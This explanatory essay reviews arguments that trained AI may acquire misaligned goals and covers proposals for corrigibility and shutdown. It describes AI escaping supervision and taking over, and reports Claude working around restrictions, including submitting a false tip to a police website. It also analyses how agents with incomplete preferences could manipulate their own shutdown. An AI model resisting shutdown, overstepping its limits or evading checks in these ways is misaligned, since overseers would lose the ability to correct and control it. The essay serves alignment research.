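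Another commenter argued that an AI's goal could refer to a concept that the AI refines over time, partly through human feedback. Such a goal might continue to match what developers intended as the AI learned more, and developers might steer toward it by adjusting the model's internal representations. The reply was that refinable goals are possible, but behavioral training can't ensure one, because it would have to produce one very specific arrangement out of many that lead to the same behavior. Developers could redirect an AI's search toward the right concept only if they understood how the AI represents concepts and pursues goals. An AI with a well-aimed goal of this kind would largely escape the argument for misalignment, so the strength of that argument depends heavily on whether research on the insides of models can give developers a way to ensure such a goal.

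### From misaligned goals to catastrophe

Gillen and Barnett also doubt that people could safely get this much research out of a misaligned AI by supervising it, since the supervisors would not fully understand the work. If the AI escapes, Gillen and Barnett expect it to compete with people for resources and power, which are useful for almost any goal. They count either human extinction or a total loss of human control over the future as a catastrophe.

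One objection is that an AI with modest goals might be satisfied quickly and do little harm. Gillen and Barnett reply that developers will ask for very ambitious work, and that training probably produces goals with many parts, at least some of which have no natural stopping point. Not every error in an AI's goals would be disastrous. An AI whose idea of a good outcome is slightly wrong everywhere is much less dangerous than one whose idea is badly wrong in a few places, because a strong optimizer will seek out those places, as in extremal Goodhart.

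One commenter objected that the argument assumes a sudden jump from an AI that people control to one that can do whatever it likes. If AI systems instead gain power gradually, the commenter argued, they will have to live with people and with each other for a long time, and trade and law are usually less wasteful than war. The AI systems could become far richer than people just by selling their labor. They would also have reason to protect property rights, since each generation of AI will itself eventually become obsolete.

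The reply was that the argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump. Misaligned AIs could obey the law while it was enforced against them, and build up trust and power until they no longer had to. They could also cooperate with each other and exclude people. In an economy run by AIs that care about people roughly as much as people care about flies, human labor would be worth almost nothing. The commenter answered that people could still own capital and receive something like a pension, and that AIs that benefit from stable laws might uphold those payments too.

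So if progress is gradual, the argument needs an extra assumption, that AIs would gain more by jointly disregarding human property than by keeping a system of law that protects everyone's. Another commenter, who found the argument basically right, put the chance that the scenario ends in violent conflict closer to 70% than 95%. He also thought a peaceful future in which AIs own most of the universe could be about as bad as a violent takeover. Others would not call that future a catastrophe if everyone alive were much better off, and according to the reply, it would indeed be misleading to call it one without explaining that use of the word.

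### The evidence of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." A commenter noted late in the year that the AI had behaved well.

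Gillen and Barnett's list of hard tasks includes proving Fermat's Last Theorem, along with the Apollo program and the Human Genome Project, so they can't dismiss this by saying they didn't mean mathematics. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis surely belongs on the same list, and Claude did much of the work without any reported catastrophe. That counts against the broadest reading of the report, on which any AI that can do a hard task is already too dangerous to use.

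Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weaker evidence against the argument as Gillen defended it in the comments, because he made an exception there for formal proof. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). People could trust the result without trusting Claude's motives, and a correct proof stays correct whatever happens afterward. But the exception fits awkwardly with the list. If Fermat's Last Theorem is a hard task and people can specify its solution without mentioning the future, then difficulty and novelty alone don't force an AI to have goals about the world.

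In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In July, for example, one Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). In most of the cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

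These incidents are most relevant to Gillen's disagreement with MacDermott. They show that a capable model doesn't always keep to the methods its developers intended, and that it sometimes treats a restriction as one more obstacle. Gillen predicted roughly this about the computer chips. But a model that merely pursues its assigned task too hard would do the same, so the incidents are weak evidence that Claude has long-term goals of its own.

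Neither case tests the core claim. Gillen and Barnett expect a misaligned AI to behave well while its work resembles its training, so good behavior on a proof is consistent with both their view and their critics'. A workaround on a website shows that a constraint failed, but not what the AI would pursue after years of directing its own research. A stronger test would be a long project with real consequences, in which the AI learned much that its developers had not taught it and had real opportunities to misbehave.

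### What Gillen would now change

In a later review of the report, Gillen wrote that he still thinks it is pretty good and stands by the arguments. He was less happy with its influence, because it didn't seem to have made his and Barnett's beliefs much more common. He thought most alignment research still misunderstood the main difficulties.

Gillen now considers the section on training the report's central section. He describes its argument as a more general form of Joe Carlsmith's counting argument, which holds that many different goals would lead an AI to fake good behavior in training, so one of them is a likely result. Gillen's version relies less on deliberate deception and more on the messiness of trained systems, which he compares to biology. He thinks readers usually miss that advanced AI would be "a dynamic system that learns and grows", and that training doesn't settle the details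 that determine how it grows.

Gillen would move the material on planning and learning into a separate post, because he and Barnett had tried too hard to persuade people who doubt that trained AI can have goals. He also now prefers to start from the point that some tasks require an AI to have true beliefs about the world. He finds that people read less into this than into talk of goals, though he considers the two framings ultimately equivalent.

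Gillen would also make the section on supervising misaligned AI a separate post. That field has grown popular since 2024, but it still looks to him like largely a waste of time, and he doesn't know whether or where his and Barnett's argument against it went wrong. He thinks the section on catastrophe was probably unnecessary. He would cut at least half the words and change the title, which he says he can never remember.

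## Corrigibility: can an AI be built to accept shutdown?

If training leaves an AI's goals partly to chance, developers need to be able to stop and correct it. But most goals, such as the cake designer's goal of high ratings, give an AI a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Developers could make being off attractive to the cake designer too, but if it came to prefer being off to baking, it would turn itself off.

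They might try to make the two exactly equal. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, explains why that balance is fragile. If the bakery buys a better oven, running becomes slightly more attractive and the AI resists shutdown, while a broken oven makes it seek shutdown. Two theorems show more generally that, under some harmless-looking assumptions, an agent will rarely lack a preference about when it shuts down.

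Gillen has criticized two proposed ways around this problem and offered a narrower safeguard of his own.

### Will a nearly corrigible AI help to fix itself?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested that developers don't have to make an AI perfectly corrigible. An AI that only roughly shares its overseers' preferences still knows that they would like a closer match, so it should help them achieve one. He called the range of AIs that would correct themselves in this way a basin of attraction.

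Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, relies on a similar idea. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that training a model to pursue human goals also rewards it for persisting, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. He would therefore train an AI with corrigibility as its only goal, with no moral values and no aim of being harmless. A goal like curing cancer gives an AI a reason to stay switched on, which an AI that wants only to be correctable doesn't have.

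In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen says Harms's AI would ultimately want to empower the person in charge and not to manipulate them. Gillen sees a tension when the AI and the person design the next version together, because the AI may have a lot to gain from letting the person make certain mistakes. Its aversion to manipulation has to be strong enough to stop it from doing so.

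In MIRI's older notion of corrigibility, which involves no basin, the AI permanently understands that it may be flawed. Engineers have to get this one property right in advance so that they can fix everything else later. Gillen compares such an AI to someone who follows moral rules because they usually lead to good results. That person will break a rule once they are sure that doing so would be better. To keep to the rules, they must never become fully confident in some parts of their own reasoning, even though they often become confident about other things. Gillen thinks this is possible in principle but would be an impressive achievement in a realistic AI. In the essay, he instead criticizes plans that rely on finding and fixing flaws in corrigibility itself as they appear.

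He illustrates it with a cargo ship of a completely new type. The builders can test it on a lake as often as they like, but they have to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests reveal leaks and drag, which the builders can fix, but not what storm waves do to rusted bolts. To account for that, the builders need to estimate the largest stresses the ship will meet and work out how strong each part has to be.

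The most serious test of an AI comes after it has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself with the engineers' approval, and thought hard about why it does what it does. Developers test it before most of this has happened. When they see bad behavior, the easiest remedy is to train against examples of it, which removes the behavior but may leave the cause. Gillen says the process then stalls, because the visible problems are gone and developers don't understand the models well enough to predict the rest.

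An AI might behave well by imagining what an overseer would approve of. If it does this only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does, it will stop doing so as it learns more. If it imagines the overseer in great detail, it will know which misdeeds the overseer would miss.

Reading the AI's written reasoning might reveal some of this. Gillen expects the signs to be ambiguous, and he expects developers to retrain the AI until the signs disappear and then trust it with more freedom. The one good outcome he foresees from this approach is that engineers, or the AIs working with them, realize how bad they are at spotting such problems and push for a pause and for AI designs whose beliefs and desires people can inspect.

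In the basin picture, the AI should report its own flaws. Gillen answers that the AI, like its developers, is guessing about the most important changes ahead. A commenter asked why the AI couldn't, for a period, run into the problems and still flag them. Gillen granted that this could happen, for instance if the AI gradually noticed that it was outgrowing its overseer, but he expected most changes to be faster, because people who stop endorsing a habit usually know it at once. The commenter pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages. Gillen accepted this as a decent analogy, with the developers as the pastor trying to catch the doubts early, and agreed that this can sometimes work.

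That is a significant concession for someone who thinks the approach is almost certain to fail. If the changes are gradual, the outcome depends on how often developers can repair a flaw instead of hiding it, and Gillen has only a rough estimate of that. He made the estimate by listing flaws that every available test would miss and judging how plausible each one was. He acknowledges that someone looking for flaws may count far-fetched ones, but he thinks people also tend to overlook flaws because they have the intended design in mind.

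The essay led one reader who had defended roughly the basin idea to agree that there isn't much of a basin. Harms himself has written that big changes to an AI's design have a good chance of knocking it out of the basin.

Another commenter thought corrigibility was simpler, because an AI that wants to serve people and is unsure what they want will ask questions and learn from corrections. Gillen replied that it stops being corrigible after enough learning, because an AI that is confident it knows what people want has little reason to defer to them. The commenter countered that a good reasoner can always change its mind, and that seeing frightened people try to switch it off should make it reconsider. But then shutdown depends on persuading the AI, and developers need shutdown most when the AI's reasoning has gone wrong.

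### A goal that includes its own test

In *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (January 2025), Gillen proposes a safeguard for an AI whose goal turns out to be badly described. It is based on the use of validation sets in machine learning. A model can do well on its training data by learning quirks that don't hold elsewhere, so researchers test it on data they kept out of training. Gillen suggests describing a goal in more ways than necessary, giving the AI part of the description to plan with, and checking the plan against the rest.

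Suppose the goal is that the user has hot coffee on the desk in five minutes. The designers could hold back these conditions, among others:

- nobody in the vicinity spends much more or less money than usual
- the number of people in the house stays the same
- there are no loud noises in the house
- the building's use of energy and water stays within normal bounds
- the kettle in the kitchen boils the water.

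A plan to pay a neighbor a fortune to rush over with a cup would achieve the goal but fail the first two checks. A plan that passes is reassuring because the AI didn't design it to pass. Passing is no longer reassuring if the designers keep rewriting the goal until some plan passes, or if the AI knows about the checks and treats them as another obstacle.

To deal with an AI that does know, Gillen makes the test part of what it wants. Let g be the goal and let h be the statement that g is correctly specified. The AI's full goal is then

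u = g if h is true, otherwise shutdown

The AI learns about h by working out what plan it would make if g were its only goal, then checking that plan against the conditions the designers held back.

The AI has a reason to keep the test accurate. Suppose it thinks h is 80% likely, and scores 1 for doing what u requires and 0 for anything else. If it makes the coffee without testing, its expected score is 0.8. If it first runs a perfectly reliable test, its expected score is 1, because it will make coffee when h is true and shut down when h is false. If it rigs the test to produce a pass, its expected score is still 0.8, because rigging the test doesn't make the description of the goal any more accurate.

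This works only if the AI treats h as a fact it cannot change, like a past event. Gillen thinks that could be very hard to arrange in an advanced AI. As a backup, he would give the shutdown branch a higher score than the coffee branch. If the AI then finds a way to change h, it will make h false and shut down, which makes it useless rather than dangerous.

The test also requires the AI to model how it would plan if it had no information about the test. Gillen calls this a "load bearing assumption" but considers it reasonable, because a game-playing program routinely models an opponent who has less information than it does. A bigger obstacle is that designers would have to write the goal in terms that connect to the AI's own model of the world, which nobody knows how to do. Once a plan has passed the test, the AI pursues g and has the usual reasons to keep running. Gillen presents the scheme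 as a patch for Goodhart's law and does not claim that it solves corrigibility.

One commenter objected that people want AI to find clever, unexpected solutions, and that only our reaction separates those from exploiting a badly described goal. The commenter concluded that a system that blocks one will block the other. Gillen replied that the real difference is whether the plan takes advantage of a gap between the description and what people want, and that clever solutions will pass if the designers hold back only things they really want.

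The commenter then separated conditions that people care about from conditions that only describe the solution they have in mind. Holding back the first kind is good conservative engineering, as long as a shutdown leads the designers to rework the design. Holding back the second kind rules out unexpected solutions. Gillen agreed and admitted that the post may have included too much of the second kind. The coffee example has both kinds. People want a quiet house, but few would mind if the AI found a good way to make coffee without the kettle.

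Thornley raised a different problem. To be useful, the AI must prefer some plans to others. For example, it should prefer plan A+, which makes excellent coffee, to plan A, which makes decent coffee. If it can rank every pair of outcomes, shutdown can't tie with both. If shutdown ties with A, the AI prefers A+ to shutdown and may try to help A+ pass the test. If shutdown ties with A+, the AI prefers shutdown to A and may try to make A fail. Thornley suggested that the AI should have no preference between its plan passing and failing the test, which requires incomplete preferences.

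Gillen answered that this ranking leaves out h. Excellent coffee from a well-described goal is a different outcome from excellent coffee from a badly described one, and u scores them differently. The AI may prefer h to be true, as a patient prefers to be healthy, and still want an accurate test. Thornley doubted the comparison, because a patient wants accurate results in order to get well, and nobody can assume that an AI wants what people really want. Gillen replied that u makes the truth about h useful to the AI even if g is a poor description. That is right if designers can install u exactly and keep the AI from influencing h, but by Gillen's own account, training can't ensure either.

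### Agents that don't rank long lives against short ones

Thornley's alternative starts from the fact that people's preferences can be incomplete. Someone may prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between either one and pistachio. Their preferences are incomplete because making the mint slightly better doesn't settle the choice between mint and pistachio. The knife-edge theorems assume complete preferences, so they don't apply to such a person.

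Thornley would give an AI this kind of gap between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is a possible life of the AI from start to shutdown. The AI would have preferences between trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Having no preference here means that the AI picks at random. Developers can train this by lowering the reward when the AI keeps choosing the same length, while hiding its earlier choices from it. Thornley and colleagues tried the method on simple agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), and it worked well.

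In practice, an AI can only change its chances of running longer before shutdown. Thornley argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference among them, just as a customer who has no preference among the flavors on a prize wheel won't bribe the server to bias the spin. He calls this property Neutrality. Suppose two options each give some chance to the same set of times until shutdown. If one option is at least as good as the other for every time in the set, and better for at least one, the agent chooses it, whatever the probabilities of those times.

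Suppose an AI cares only about paperclips and can either allow or resist shutdown. If it resists, it loses one paperclip at the start.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An AI that maximizes the average resists shutdown. A neutral AI compares 1 with 0 and 3 with 2, so it allows the shutdown, even though its goal is still misaligned. The proposal is attractive because developers only need to train one simple property and don't have to get the AI's other preferences right.

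The traditional worry about incomplete preferences is the money pump. An agent that prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom, and has no preference between either of them and anchovy, might swap pepperoni for anchovy, then anchovy for mushroom, and end up with a pizza it likes less than the one it started with. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments or modify themselves in ways that make their preferences complete. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to such a plan irrational, but a developer only needs it to be possible.

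Gillen sided with Wentworth and Lorell. He at first thought that the mere possibility of a money pump gave an agent a reason to complete its preferences, but after an exchange with Thornley he conceded that this was a mistake and that the argument needed a further assumption. He then proposed a version in which the agent changes the odds of its own future choices. Suppose it has a mushroom pizza, which it can trade for an anchovy pizza, which it can then trade for pepperoni. If it chooses at random at each step, it ends up with mushroom half the time, and with anchovy and pepperoni a quarter of the time each. It could instead commit in advance to keeping the chance of anchovy at a quarter and ending up with pepperoni whenever it would have had mushroom, which raises the chance of pepperoni to three quarters.

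In September 2024 Gillen raised the objection with Tan Zhi-Xuan, who had used Thornley's work in a paper on the role of preferences in alignment. Gillen said that an agent following Thornley's rule sometimes takes the worse path through a money pump, but he later retracted this, explaining that he had misread one of Thornley's comments. The retraction matters for the pizza example because an agent that follows the rule and sees that pepperoni will be available never settles for mushroom, so it gains nothing by committing in advance.

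Zhi-Xuan also pointed to Sami Petersen, who argues in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) that agents with gaps in their preferences need not choose plans they consider worse. Under Petersen's rule, the agent picks any plan for which it has no preferred alternative, and sticks to it. Gillen thought this made the incompleteness useless, because designers who are happy with several complete rankings can choose one themselves, and Petersen's rule only lets the AI make the same arbitrary choice just before it acts.

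Gillen then gave Zhi-Xuan an example that doesn't depend on the retracted point. An agent makes an observation, which is lucky 90% of the time and unlucky otherwise. It can then shut itself down or carry on. It prefers carrying on after a lucky observation to carrying on after an unlucky one, and has no preference between either of these and shutdown. By default, it shuts down half the time regardless of what it saw.

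Before looking, it could instead commit to shutting down every time after an unlucky observation and 44.4% of the time after a lucky one. The total chance of shutdown is then 10% + 0.444 × 90% = 50%, the same as before.

| | Lucky, carries on | Unlucky, carries on | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Commitment | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Gillen concludes that Thornley's rule favors the commitment, and Neutrality does imply this. Shutdown is equally good under both policies, but with the commitment, an agent that keeps running is certain to have been lucky, instead of 90% likely. The agent has manipulated its shutdown without changing the probability of shutdown. Gillen left people out of the example for simplicity, but says it works the same way if a person controls the button and the agent can disconnect or press it. Such an agent would protect itself from shutdown when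 things were going well by its own standards, which may be when people want to stop it if its goals are misaligned.

Gillen says Petersen's rule doesn't help, because an agent that picks the best plan in advance and keeps to it will make the same commitment. Zhi-Xuan promised to think about the example, and noted that Thornley had discussed similar cases as "managing the news" and had acknowledged them as a limitation.

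Thornley's 2025 paper doesn't discuss Gillen's example. The closest case it covers is an AI that takes surviving an attempted shutdown as evidence of its own power. If the AI resists and survives, it expects to make many more paperclips, so resisting looks better for a long life and worse for a short one, and Neutrality doesn't determine whether it resists. Thornley expects this to matter little in practice. Surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the AI would barely resist. The effect should also fade as the AI learns how powerful it is, and people can make resistance less worthwhile.

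These replies apply only partly here. An AI can learn once how powerful it is, but it will keep having good and bad luck. Greater drawbacks to the commitment would help only if they outweighed the benefit. Thornley extends Neutrality so that the agent can make long-term investments. Under this extension, the agent adds up the expected value for each length of life and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 after a lucky observation and 0 after an unlucky one. The commitment raises the expected value of a long life from 9 to 10, so the agent would give up nearly half a unit of value in each of the two lengths to make it.

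The manipulation depends on the agent making a plan before the observation and sticking to it afterward. An agent that decided only after the observation would have no preference about shutdown in either case, and would choose at random. But Thornley's defense against money pumps also relies on the agent sticking to a plan. A full answer to Gillen would have to explain how an agent could stick to plans to avoid bad trades without also using them to choose when it can be shut down.
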